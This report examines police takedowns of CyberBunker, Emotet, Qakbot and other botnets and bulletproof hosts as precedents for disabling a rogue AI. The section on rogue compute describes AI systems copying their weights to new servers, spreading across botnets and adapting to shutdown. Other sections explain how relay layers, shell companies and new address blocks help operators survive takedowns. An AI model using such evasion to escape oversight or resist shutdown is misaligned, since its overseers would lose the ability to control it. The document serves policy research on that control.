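# Police takedowns of bulletproof hosting and botnets as precedents for disabling rogue compute

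## What are botnets and bulletproof hosts, and why compare them with rogue AI?

A botnet is a network of hacked computers or other devices that its operator controls remotely. A bulletproof host is a business that rents out servers and advertises that it ignores abuse complaints and police requests. Botnet operators need servers that stay online, which bulletproof hosts provide, so police who investigate one often find the other.

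For more than a decade, police have shut down botnets and bulletproof hosts through takedowns, which are coordinated actions to seize, redirect or disconnect a service's infrastructure. In 2019 German police raided CyberBunker, a host inside a former military bunker. International teams took over the botnets Emotet in 2021 and Qakbot in 2023. The most recent large operation took place in November 2026. AI safety researchers face a related problem, which is how governments would switch off an uncontrolled AI system running on computers in unknown locations. Botnet and hosting takedowns are among the closest real precedents.

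### From infection to command

DanaBot is an unusually well-documented example of a botnet, because several security companies published what they knew about it when US authorities seized its servers in May 2025. Its developers rented the malware to other criminals, typically for several thousand dollars a month, according to the US Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*. Prosecutors said it infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage.

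Suppose someone searches the web for a free network tool. ESET, a Slovak security company that had tracked the DanaBot malware since 2018, found that the criminals spreading it bought Google ads for fake software sites, where the download bundled the genuine program with the malware. (Other fake sites offered to fix an invented computer problem and got visitors to run a command that the page had secretly copied to their clipboard.) The person runs the installer and typically notices nothing. The malware contains a list of server addresses, and the computer now contacts one of them over port 443, which encrypted web pages also use.

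The machine at that address is a command-and-control server, a computer that sends orders to the infected machines and collects data from them. In DanaBot's case, it was only a relay to other servers. *Inside DanaBot's infrastructure*, a report by the security firm Team Cymru and Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, describes the layers behind it. About 150 first-tier servers were active on an average day, and they passed traffic to a second tier of at least five or six servers. Most of the second-tier servers had a third-tier server of their own. Every third-tier server that the researchers could identify was in Russia, and these probably hosted the panel, the program that paying customers use to view and manage the infected machines. Customers often put another relay between themselves and the panel's server.

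A command travels back down the same chain. For example, the customer opens the panel and chooses the function that copies files from a victim's hard disk, which criminals commonly use to steal cryptocurrency wallets. The infected computer checks in at a set interval, picks up the instruction through the relays, carries it out and sends the files back up the chain. Another function installs further malware, and ESET saw customers use it to deliver ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Malware that mainly installs other malware, often for paying customers, is called a loader.

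The layers protect the top tier. An investigator who examines an infected computer finds only first-tier addresses, and losing one of those does the operator little harm. If all the relay chains fail, DanaBot can fall back on Tor, an anonymity network that hides where a server is. DanaBot's developers originally used a single central server for everyone, and ESET suspects they moved away from it partly because it was vulnerable to disruption. Black Lotus Labs notes that Emotet and Qakbot used the same layered layout.

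This design is useful to police because it narrows from about 150 relays to a handful of servers and then to a panel. Anyone who reaches the upper tiers can cut off everything below them. But operators can choose where to put those tiers, and DanaBot's operators put theirs in Russia. Other botnets are peer-to-peer and have no upper tier to target, because the infected machines pass commands to one another without a fixed central server.

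### What a bulletproof host sells

Ordinary companies unknowingly rent out some of these servers. A single cloud provider, for example, hosted between a quarter and a third of DanaBot's first-tier relays. But an ordinary provider will probably remove a criminal server once someone complains, so criminals who want to avoid removal rent from bulletproof hosts instead.

The Australian Signals Directorate calls the word "bulletproof" "pure marketing" in *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025), and considers these services just as open to disruption as any other host. Customers pay for the host's refusal to end the lease when victims or police write in. Some hosts refuse indirectly, by demanding onerous paperwork before they will consider a takedown request, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner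 agencies.

The simplest kind of bulletproof host owns a building and fills it with its own machines, as CyberBunker did. The host fully controls the hardware, but police can raid the building.

Some bulletproof hosts lease servers or addresses from ordinary data centres and cloud companies, then sublet them to criminals. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, this is increasingly common, and some of the resold capacity is stolen. The legitimate supplier may not know about it, and neither may the upstream provider (the network company that connects a host to the rest of the internet). Criminal servers then share networks with those of lawful customers, so blocking the whole network blocks those customers too. Leasing also makes a seizure less damaging to the host. Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes hosts that avoid the risks of physical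 servers and quickly reroute traffic after a police seizure.

Some hosts consist largely of shell companies and the blocks of internet addresses they hold. Every computer on the internet needs a numerical address, and a network announces its blocks of addresses under an identifier called an autonomous system number. CISA and its partners warn that a host can get a new number from an internet registry in two to five business days and then move the same addresses under it, so filters that target the old number stop working.

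Virtualine, a host that also traded under at least five other names, offered this kind of manoeuvre as a product. In March 2026 it advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers whose servers had prompted an official police request. Under the plan, it would move the server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch it back on, according to the US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

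Real hosts mix these forms. They also often place their infrastructure in countries with weak or no cybercrime laws, a problem police can't solve with technical skill.

### What a takedown can attack

Police can go after the servers, the domain names and addresses, the infected machines, or the people. Each choice leaves something standing.

Seizing servers has the most immediate effect. In the DanaBot operation, agents of the US Defense Criminal Investigative Service seized command-and-control servers, including dozens of virtual ones in the United States. CrowdStrike, a security company that assisted, judged that this effectively ended the operators' ability to send commands. But the malware stayed on the victims' computers, and US agents had no power to seize the machines in Russia. An operator with a good backup and some money can rent new servers, and one of the machines in Russia appeared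 to be a backup server that received large volumes of data every month from at least two third-tier servers.

A domain name is the readable name that points to a server. Police with a court order can take over the name so that visitors no longer reach the service through it, but the server keeps running. When US authorities announced the seizure of virtualine.net on 27 October 2026, the Justice Department acknowledged in its announcement that Virtualine was still hosting a criminal client's website. Seizing a name also has no effect on malware that carries numerical addresses in its code.

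Police or researchers usually act on the infected machines by redirecting them to a sinkhole, a server they control. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes how a US-led operation sinkholed the peer-to-peer botnet Sality on 31 August 2026. At its peak, Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines. A sinkhole cuts the operator off and lets investigators count the victims, but the malware remains until somebody deletes it. Police had the malware deleted remotely in the Emotet and Qakbot operations.

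Cleaning up can take a lot of work. The criminals behind Gootloader, another piece of malware, had infected WordPress websites to make their malicious pages rank higher in search results. In November 2026 the Dutch police and their partners disinfected 681 websites and also acted against 14 servers in the Netherlands and 218 domain names, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). An operator who still has the code can infect new machines even after a thorough clean-up.

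The people behind these operations have the skills and motive to start again, and they are the hardest target to reach. US prosecutors charged 16 defendants over DanaBot, but when they announced the charges, neither of the two alleged ringleaders they named was in custody, and prosecutors believed both were in Russia. After the 2023 Qakbot takedown, the botnet's alleged leader and his partners kept attacking companies without a botnet, the US Department of Justice alleges, by tricking employees. Even when police arrest the operators, the code survives, and anyone else who has a copy can use it again.

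### Rogue AI and rogue compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, defines loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which nobody controls what one or more general-purpose AI systems do, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

In this report, a rogue AI is one that operates outside the control of any person or organisation. The definition leaves open whether such an AI would also be extremely hard to stop, because police experience might help to judge that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a broader definition, which also covers people passively ceding control to AI systems. That may be a serious problem, but it involves no hidden servers and a takedown would not address it.

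Rogue compute means the rented, stolen or hidden computers on which a rogue AI runs. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers systems that could acquire computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Researchers call these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. The paper argues that if a catastrophically dangerous system with these abilities got loose, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult.

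The difficulty of shutting down a rogue AI depends heavily on where its copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats an AI confined to data centres as relatively straightforward to shut down, once someone has found the right ones. It leaves open whether a shutdown is feasible if the copies are spread over personal computers, and one of its pessimistic scenarios is an AI running on a botnet. The comparison is therefore partly literal, because a rogue AI might run on hacked machines, and a host that ignores the police would be an obvious place for it to rent servers.

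Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that planning for such incidents is a new field and that most of the directly relevant work is about a year old. His framework adopts the safety report's definition and starts from the infrastructure that an AI needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Authorities would first cut the AI off from this infrastructure and then eliminate the AI itself. If they relaxed the cutoff before eliminating every copy, dormant copies on scattered devices could start up again, which is also a problem with botnets.

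Researchers disagree about whether governments will ever need such plans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it recommends monitoring the capabilities that would enable them. The Singapore Consensus, two months earlier, reported early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. Past police operations can't settle this disagreement, but they offer evidence of how well authorities would cope if the need arose.

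Disabling rogue AI looks like the same core task as taking down botnets and bulletproof hosts. Authorities must find and disable computers spread over many countries while a person or an AI tries to keep them running. But AI systems differ from botnets in what they need to run and in how they might respond, and those differences could matter more than the resemblance.

Operations can be compared on three measures. Lead time is the time from the start of an investigation to the takedown. Coordination needed is the number of countries, agencies and companies that had to act together, along with the legal steps required. Reappearance is renewed activity after a takedown, by the same service, the same code or the same people under a new name.

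The password-stealing malware StealC illustrates the last two. Police and Microsoft dismantled its servers in June 2026. By November its operators had rebuilt the network, and investigators traced it to Virtualine, as Martin (2026) reported in *European authorities take down StealC malware servers for second time this year*. Police from nine countries took part in the second operation, which removed more than 100 StealC servers and led to no arrests. Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, was optimistic about the rebuilding, saying that criminals who set up new infrastructure after a police action leave new leads.

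## How did German police shut down CyberBunker?

CyberBunker was a bulletproof host that spent six years in a former military bunker above Traben-Trarbach, a town in western Germany. Police raided it on 26 September 2019, after an investigation of about five years. They knew where the servers were for most of that time, but they still had to prove that the operators knew what their customers were doing. Much of the trial's outcome later depended on the same question.

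### From the Netherlands to the Mosel

The business began in another bunker, a former NATO site in the Dutch town of Goes. Herman-Johan Xennt, a Dutchman, bought it in 1995 and later ran a hosting company there, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In 2002, firefighters responding to a fire there found an ecstasy laboratory. Xennt said he thought he had sublet the space to a painting company, and prosecutors never charged anyone over the lab. But the authorities refused him a business licence, and the servers had to move. Guido Blaauw, whose company later bought the Dutch bunker, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2019) that the servers were in Amsterdam for the next 11 years, while the company kept telling clients they were in the bunker.

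In June 2013, a Dutch foundation chaired by Xennt bought the Traben-Trarbach site from the German federal government. The site had 13 hectares of land and a bunker with five underground floors and more than 300 rooms, according to the ruling on the later appeals from Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2023). The news site Aussiedlerbote put the price at 450,000 euros. The town council had no say in the sale. The mayor had once worked in the bunker as a programmer, so he phoned Xennt and asked to see it. In *Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground* (2020), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, he recalled visiting twice and being able to look behind every door he wanted to. Xennt promised the town at least 80 jobs, which never came.

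Xennt's group gradually moved all its servers into the German bunker and hid the move. Its website implied that the data centre was still in the Netherlands. The group had also registered most of its internet addresses to a Dutch letterbox company, so police who looked up an address found that company's name.

Customers ordered by email under any name they liked, and more than 90% of the rent arrived in bitcoin. CyberBunker advertised that it would host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and that it would keep customers online "no matter what". (Police found sites with child abuse images on the servers anyway.)

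CyberBunker's best-known customer was Wall Street Market, a marketplace on the darknet, which people can reach only with special software. The site looked much like eBay, but its vendors sold mostly drugs, along with forged documents and stolen card data. Its operators rented CyberBunker servers from October 2016 to May 2019 and were paying 3,735 euros a month by the end. The trial court counted 239,617 drug deals on the site in that time, worth about 41 million euros. Other customers ran the drug market Cannabis Road, a criminal forum called Fraudsters and two shops for synthetic drugs. Investigators believe that someone used a server in the bunker to direct an attack on more than a million Deutsche Telekom routers in November 2016.

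All this crime drew steady complaints, mostly from private organisations that track online abuse. The staff left about 80% of them unread. They ignored most of the rest, or replied under a false name that the abuse would stop. Meanwhile, they offered the customer a new address, or a paid "stealth service" that would hide the address from investigators. They switched off a few servers after repeated complaints, but only because they feared that their upstream provider would block their addresses or cut off the whole bunker.

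That caution may explain why CyberBunker looked so normal from outside. Upstream providers tend to drop bulletproof hosts after complaints, so researchers usually look for networks that keep changing providers. That method would have missed CyberBunker. Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021), in *CyberBunker 2.0*, checked archived routing records from June 2013 until the raid and found that its three blocks of addresses had kept the same providers. Its traffic was more suspicious. The researchers found that someone was using CyberBunker's network to scan the equivalent of more than 22 million internet addresses for vulnerable routers, and they saw patterns that suggested command-and-control servers.

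### Proving what the operators knew

DW explained after the raid that German prosecutors can't charge a hosting company over a customer's illegal website unless they can prove that the company knew about the illegal activity and supported it. Finding drug markets on servers in the bunker would therefore not be enough to charge the company.

Jörg Angerer, a senior prosecutor in Koblenz, took an interest in CyberBunker because of its history, but more than a year passed before a formal investigation began. In 2015 a police cybercrime unit joined the case. Later that year it tapped a cable into the data centre and copied the traffic. Investigators found web pages for drug dealing, fraud and other crimes in the unencrypted traffic. This was good evidence against the customers, but it showed little about what Xennt and his staff knew.

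To show that CyberBunker actively helped clients it knew to be committing crimes, the police posed as a customer. Data Center Dynamics, drawing on an account in The New Yorker, reports that the unit bought thousands of dollars' worth of bitcoin, built a website that looked like a fraudulent lottery and tried to get CyberBunker to host it. The disguise was plausible. Lalji and Ullrich (2020) report in *Cyberbunker 2.0* that a CyberBunker-linked website listed more than 6,000 darknet sites, including some that offered fraudulent bitcoin lotteries.

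A test site lets police deal with the host as a customer and see what its staff write when a client is obviously doing something wrong. It is probably weaker evidence about real crimes, because a fake lottery run by police has no victims.

When the BGH reviewed how the trial court had established the defendants' knowledge, it named three main sources: a full confession by the site's manager, CyberBunker's own website, and the contents of seized servers and other storage devices. It did not list the test site. The confession and the seized data came from the arrests and the raid, so police had to build a case for the raid before they could get most of their best evidence.

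### The raid

The bunker had iron doors, and its grounds had a fence, surveillance cameras and guard dogs. More than 600 officers took part in the operation, including GSG 9, the elite unit of Germany's federal police. Gizmodo reported that Johannes Kunz, the regional criminal police chief, called it a huge success "that we were able at all" to get officers inside. Kunz said his teams had also cracked the data centre's digital protections.

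The police acted when they knew the building would be empty, because everyone would be out at a dinner to celebrate an employee's recent inheritance. Officers made the arrests at a local restaurant and in Schwalbach, a town near Frankfurt. The timing probably mattered more than the number of officers, because anyone left inside could have tried to destroy the servers' hard drives. Xennt had once destroyed one after an official enquiry about a drug market on the server.

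Police also searched premises in the Netherlands, Poland and Luxembourg, according to CoinDesk's *German Police Seize Second Crypto-Fueled Cyberbunker* (2019), and took over at least two of the group's domain names. But all the important servers were in Traben-Trarbach, so the operation depended much less on foreign police than most botnet takedowns do.

Reports differ on how much the police seized. Reports from the days after the raid give a figure of about 200 servers. Data Center Dynamics, writing after the verdict, lists 403 servers, 412 hard drives, 65 USB sticks, 61 laptops and computers, 57 phones and about 100,000 euros in cash. The later list is the better one to use because the lower figure was most likely a provisional count, made when officers had only just begun to search a building with hundreds of rooms. The seized data came to more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes.

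DW reported 13 arrests, but Krebs on Security and Data Center Dynamics reported seven arrests among 13 suspects, which fits DW's statement that seven people were in custody.

### Eight convictions and 250,000 acquittals

The trial opened in Trier in October 2020. The eight defendants were Xennt, two of his sons, his partner (who kept the books), and four others who had managed the site or looked after the servers. Prosecutors charged them with running a criminal organisation and with aiding about 250,000 crimes that customers and their users had committed through the servers. The defence argued that the group had not known what was on the servers.

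On 13 December 2021 the court convicted all eight defendants of membership in a criminal organisation but acquitted them of aiding the 250,000 crimes. Xennt received five years and nine months in prison. Six others received sentences from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth received a one-year suspended sentence.

That charge failed because German law requires an accomplice to intend to help and to recognise the essential features of the crime, such as what kind of wrong it is, though not its details. Safferling, a law professor, stresses in a note on the case, *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* (2023), that willingness to support any offence at all is not enough. The defendants knew that most of their customers were breaking the law somehow, but when they rented out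 and maintained a particular server, they didn't know who the customer was or what the server was for.

The defendants' knowledge didn't count if they gained it after the crime, and the timing was close. The charges over Cannabis Road covered sales up to 24 August 2014, and Xennt learned what the site was on 26 August, from emails with the customer. The last sale that the court could establish for the synthetic-drug shops was on 23 October 2017, and the court could not rule out that Xennt and his manager first read the police enquiry about the shops a week later. The defendants found out about Wall Street Market only after police had seized a server on 2 May 2019, the day the charged period ended.

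In the first two cases CyberBunker simply carried on hosting. Cannabis Road stayed up for another five weeks, until Dutch investigators stepped in. The BGH held that continuing to host a site after learning of specific crimes on it is, in principle, criminal aiding. So prosecutors might have done better with sales from those later weeks, if they could have documented any. (Xennt did not always carry on. When he learned from a complaint in December 2016 that a customer was running a botnet, he shut the servers down at once.)

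CyberBunker took no names, asked no questions and left most complaints unread, which perversely made it harder to convict its staff of aiding its customers' crimes.

The court convicted them on the other charge because of the same policy. A group counts as a criminal organisation if its purpose includes committing serious crimes, and a member can be guilty without personally committing any of them. CyberBunker had promised to keep customers online even after it learned of specific offences, and it regularly did so. That would be aiding, so the court could treat aiding as part of the business plan without proving that any particular defendant had done it.

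European law shields hosting companies from liability for content they don't know about. The BGH helped prosecutors pursue other hosts by ruling that this protection covers neutral storage but not a service designed to keep the police out. However, a criminal organisation in German law needs a shared aim beyond each member's wish to earn money, and the court found one partly in the group's ideological commitment to an internet beyond state control. A host's staff might be harder to convict on this charge if they cared only about their wages, although the court also gave weight to how organised the group was.

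Both sides appealed, and on 12 September 2023 the BGH upheld the prison sentences and the acquittals. It reworded the convictions to say that the organisation had aimed at especially serious crimes. It also saw no reason to relax the rules on aiding in cybercrime cases, and said that any such change was up to lawmakers. Lawmakers had already made it an offence to operate criminal trading platforms on the internet, but that law took effect in October 2021, two years too late for this case.

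On appeal, the BGH rejected the trial court's calculation that 83.86% of customers used their servers for crime, because the trial court had counted servers instead of customers and had assumed that the share on the day of the raid held for all six years. The BGH did accept that criminals had used the great majority of the rented space throughout that period.

### What survived the raid

CyberBunker does not appear to have reopened. According to remarks by Angerer relayed in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021), prosecutors had opened 227 follow-up cases against its customers by the time of the verdict, but dropped most because they had no leads to the customers' identities. CyberBunker had never asked for names, so investigators often could not identify customers even with a full set of its servers.

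Those customers were free to rent elsewhere. It is not known how many did, but some were used to changing hosts. The people behind Fraudsters did so regularly, sometimes daily, and had used CyberBunker for only three stretches in 2016 and 2017.

According to SecurityWeek's *Germany Jails Operators of ‘Cyberbunker’ Darknet Hub*, the raid led to the January 2021 operation against DarkMarket, which police then called the largest darknet marketplace in the world. The raid did not lead to the closure of Wall Street Market, which German and US authorities had shut down nearly five months before the raid.

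The police seized CyberBunker's machines, but the operators still held its roughly 2,300 internet addresses and sold them to a Dutch company, Legaco, to pay their lawyers. Before putting the addresses to other use, Legaco agreed to route their traffic for two weeks to researchers at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. Lalji and Ullrich set up servers to answer on those addresses and recorded the incoming traffic.

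After the shutdown, traffic still came in at about two megabits per second. More than 7,000 source addresses sent requests that looked like infected machines reporting to a command-and-control server. One machine the researchers followed called in exactly every 90 seconds. Web requests also kept arriving for phishing pages that had imitated Apple, PayPal and the Royal Bank of Canada.

The raid cut these botnets off from their servers in the bunker, but the malware was still running on the victims' computers. Seizing servers usually leaves the malware in place, and here the sale of the bunker's IP addresses added to the risk. Legaco, which bought the addresses, cooperated with researchers, but a criminal buyer could have put new servers on them and might have been able to take command of some of the infected computers that were still trying to connect.

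The courts also took years to settle whether the hardware could be confiscated. The trial court confiscated the bunker but refused to confiscate much of the seized equipment, partly because it found the prosecutors' list too vague and could not establish who owned the machines. In 2023, four years after the raid, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected those reasons and sent the question back to the court in Trier.

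### Why such an easy target took so long

CyberBunker was an unusually easy target for a bulletproof host. All its servers were in one building, in a country with a capable police force. Its leader lived on the site, which he had bought from the government through his own foundation. The network was also fixed, with three blocks of addresses and the same upstream providers for six years. CyberBunker had no second data centre to keep its services running after the police acted. Hosts that sublet capacity from ordinary companies are not such easy targets.

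CyberBunker still ran for more than six years after the purchase. The false trail to the Netherlands may have delayed investigators at first, but by 2015 they were tapping the bunker's cable, four years before the raid. The published accounts don't detail how investigators spent those four years, but the need to prove that the operators knew about their customers' crimes is the most likely reason for much of the delay. German prosecutors had never brought such a case against a host before, and a premature raid could have left the operators free to resume business.

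Cutting CyberBunker's internet connection would probably have taken the servers offline faster. All of its traffic passed through a few upstream networks, and the operators' behaviour shows how much they feared losing them. If those networks had disconnected the bunker in 2015, the markets it hosted would have gone offline that day. But Xennt would have had time to destroy the drives, and the customers could have moved to another host within days. Those drawbacks might have been acceptable if the police had only wanted the servers offline, but they also wanted convictions, and much of the evidence was on the drives.

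## How were Emotet and Qakbot taken over?

Emotet and Qakbot were loaders whose main customers included ransomware gangs. Police took over Emotet in January 2021 and Qakbot in August 2023. In both operations, they captured the channel that carried the operators' commands and used it to disable the malware on victims' machines, but both botnets later came back.

Emotet and Qakbot used relays spread over more than 50 countries, unlike CyberBunker, which kept every important server in one building. Most of the relays belonged to people who didn't know that criminals were using them.

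### Relays on other people's computers

Both botnets spread mainly by email. A typical Emotet message carried a Word document disguised as an invoice, a shipping notice or information about Covid-19, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). If the recipient let the document's hidden code run, the computer joined the botnet and began reporting to a three-tier control system much like DanaBot's.

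Emotet's first tier was mostly hacked web servers. The operators rented the second tier, which passed traffic along, and the third, which held their control panels. Each infected machine carried a list of dozens of first-tier addresses and tried them in turn about every 15 minutes, as Newman (2021), an FBI agent, told a US court in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*.

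Qakbot's operators built their first tier out of their victims' computers by installing an extra module that turned selected Windows PCs into relays called supernodes. CISA and FBI's *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023) reports 853 supernodes in 63 countries in June 2023. They were usually on home internet connections, according to Team Cymru's *Visualizing Qakbot Infrastructure Part II* (2023), and the operators changed them often. Each infected machine had a list of 10 to 20 supernodes and tried to reach them every one to four minutes, according to an FBI affidavit that the US Department of Justice (2023) published after the takedown.

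Police could hardly collect 853 home computers from 63 countries, and the list would have been out of date before they finished.

### Why seizures have to be simultaneous

Suppose each infected machine knows 10 server addresses and police seize 95% of the servers. A machine loses contact with the operator only if all 10 of its servers are gone. If each server has a 95% chance of seizure, independently of the other nine, the chance of losing all 10 is

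0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So about 60% of the machines lose all contact, and the operator can still reach the other 40%.

An operator needs only one working address to keep control of a machine, because the operator can use it to send the machine a new list of addresses. Qakbot's machines checked in every few minutes, so an alert operator could probably have repaired most of the surviving 40% within an hour.

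Longer lists make partial seizures even less effective. With 20 addresses per machine, the top of Qakbot's range, seizing 95% of the servers cuts off only 36% of the machines. With 36 addresses, which is plausible for Emotet, it cuts off 16%. To cut off 95% of machines with 10 addresses each, police would have to seize about 99.5% of the servers.

These figures are probably somewhat too pessimistic because they assume independence. Machines infected in the same week tend to receive similar lists, so the surviving servers may cluster on the same lists, leaving fewer machines with a working address. In the best case for police, the surviving servers appear only on lists that contain no seized servers, and police cut off the full 95%. But if every machine has the same list, a single missed server on that list lets the operators reach the whole botnet.

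If one country's police make their seizures on Monday and another's on Wednesday, the operator has two days to repair a partly damaged botnet. After the Emotet operation, the Dutch police said that simultaneous action in all the countries involved was necessary to dismantle the network and prevent its reconstruction (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2021).

Police can get around this problem by taking over the botnet from the inside. If they control a server in its upper tiers, they can order each infected machine to replace its list of server addresses with addresses the police control. Each machine needs to connect only once to receive the order. Every relay still running helps deliver it, so police have a reason to leave some of the criminal infrastructure switched on.

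### Emotet, January 2021

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, and prosecutors in Frankfurt began investigating Emotet's operators in August 2018. Investigators first found control servers in Germany. Data from those servers led to others elsewhere in Europe, whose data the investigators obtained through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for requesting evidence from another state, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021).

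Britain's National Crime Agency traced the Emotet group's finances. According to its *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021), over two years the group moved $10.5 million through one virtual-currency platform and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. The botnet, which had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, therefore cost its operators perhaps $250,000 a year to run. If those figures are roughly complete, the price of new servers was unlikely to stop the group from rebuilding.

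The police needed access to the upper-tier servers, and Emotet's operators had put many of these in countries that would cooperate. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands. Police in several countries gained access to second- and third-tier servers on their own territory, and authorities in Ukraine took control of the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators.

Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine acted against Emotet on 26 January 2021. The US account also lists Sweden as assisting. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the work. German officers seized 17 servers, and at Germany's request police seized more in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine. Eurojust put Emotet's infrastructure at several hundred servers, while the UK's National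 Crime Agency reported that the partners took down at least 700. The agencies may have counted different things, since Emotet used separate servers to spread the malware, control infected machines and serve paying customers.

The police then used a captured server to reach the infected machines. Emotet regularly downloaded updates of itself, so they replaced the malware on the server with a file of their own. Newman explained to the court that a machine that was switched on and checked in would download the police file as if it were a normal update. The file changed the encryption keys so that the old operators could no longer communicate with the machine, and it replaced their list of servers with a list of police servers. The police servers acted as a sinkhole, recording each machine's internet address so that someone could warn the owner.

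The Swiss researcher Roman Hüssy, who maintains a public list of botnet controllers, told Krebs on Security that about 98 Emotet controllers were active before 25 January. On 27 January, the list had 20. If criminals had still controlled those 20, and each infected machine had known 10 addresses, about 90% of the machines could still have reached one. But it was unclear how many of the 20 the police were running, and with the update in place, the drop from 98 to 20 is weak evidence of how well the takedown worked.

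To deal with the relays on hacked web servers, the FBI notified more than 20 US hosting companies, and authorities in more than 50 countries, about hundreds of compromised addresses, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

Ukrainian police raided a home and filmed themselves seizing computers, cash and what looked like gold or silver bars. They identified two Ukrainians who had kept the infrastructure running. People close to the investigation told Krebs on Security that police in Europe had arrested several suspects, but the outlet reported that the core group was widely thought to be in Russia.

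### Why police left Emotet in place for three months

The police file was set to delete Emotet on 25 April 2021. Until then, the malware stayed on victims' computers in a quarantined form that could communicate only with the police.

Hasherezade and Segura (2021), researchers at the security company Malwarebytes, took the file apart. When it ran, it checked the computer's clock. Before the deadline it loaded a program that looked much like ordinary Emotet, except that it contacted a police server. After the deadline it would delete the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet, then stop. It would also try to move its own file to a temporary folder, but a mistake in the code meant that this step failed. The file therefore stayed on the disk, with nothing left to start it. (The first researcher to report the deadline had put it in March, because the code numbers the months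 from zero.)

In SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, a BKA spokesperson gave two reasons for the delay. It let investigators keep gathering evidence from the malware and identify infected systems so that their owners could clean them fully. Emotet often installed other malware, so a computer that lost only Emotet might still have a banking trojan or a ransomware gang's tools on it. If Emotet had deleted itself in January, many of those machines would have stopped reporting before anyone had identified them.

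After the Emotet takeover, agencies in Japan and Germany helped get warnings to the owners of infected computers. *Emotet Disruption and Outreach to Affected Users* (2021), by Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, reports that about 900 Japanese internet addresses were still contacting Emotet's infrastructure on 27 January. From 5 February, the centre's foreign partners also supplied the names of the infected computers. The names pointed to about 500 devices, a better count because a computer's address can change. The centre and Japan's internet providers then contacted the owners. In Germany, the federal cybersecurity agency passed addresses to network operators, who warned their customers.

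The delay carried some risk, because the police ran the botnet for three months and anyone who stole their new keys could have commanded it. But Emotet's operators had lost control on the first day, so deletion was less urgent. Antivirus programs could also detect Emotet more easily, because it could no longer use its servers to evade them.

The uninstaller ran on Sunday 25 April, at noon according to JPCERT/CC and at 1 p.m. according to SearchSecurity, by each computer's own clock.

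### Qakbot, August 2023

Qakbot's operators responded to the January 2021 Emotet takedown by moving their backend servers from Germany, the Netherlands and the United States to Russia, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber world hails downfall of Qakbot trojan*. Western police could no longer expect local police to help them seize the servers at the top of Qakbot's control system.

The FBI gained access to computers that Qakbot's administrators used, and to the panel that controlled the botnet. The published affidavits don't show how. Files on these computers revealed servers around the world, including eight in the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) includes a second affidavit that describes these eight. One ran 12 virtual Windows machines with different antivirus programs, and the FBI believed that the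 administrators used it to check whether new versions of Qakbot would escape detection. Another appeared to hold 333 gigabytes of email from a victim company.

The FBI obtained the encryption keys for Qakbot's messages. With these keys, anyone who knew the botnet's commands could send them to the supernodes, wherever the top server was.

The takeover had four steps:

1. The FBI used the information it had collected to identify the supernodes that were active at the time.
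2. An FBI computer contacted each one with Qakbot's own commands and keys, and told it to replace its relay module with an FBI version. The new module contained a different encryption key, which locked the administrators out.
3. The FBI told the supernodes to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of to Qakbot's second tier.
4. Ordinary infected machines checked in as usual, reached the FBI server through the supernodes and received an order to download an uninstaller.

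*Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot*, from the security company Secureworks, reports that the company's researchers saw the botnet begin to distribute the uninstaller at 23:27 UTC on Friday 25 August, and that the operators' backend stopped responding at about the same time. Other police forces kept the operators away while the FBI worked. Britain's National Crime Agency temporarily shut down Qakbot's servers in the UK, according to ITPro's *Qakbot forced offline, but history suggests it probably won't be forever*.

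The United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took part in the Qakbot takedown. They seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, 52 servers. The administrators' records showed that they received fees from about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. In one case that the FBI traced, a company paid a ransom of about $100,000, and roughly $48,000 of it went to the administrators. If that share was typical, they earned about $28 million from ransoms in those 18 months, and the police recovered less than a third of it.

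### How the Qakbot uninstaller worked

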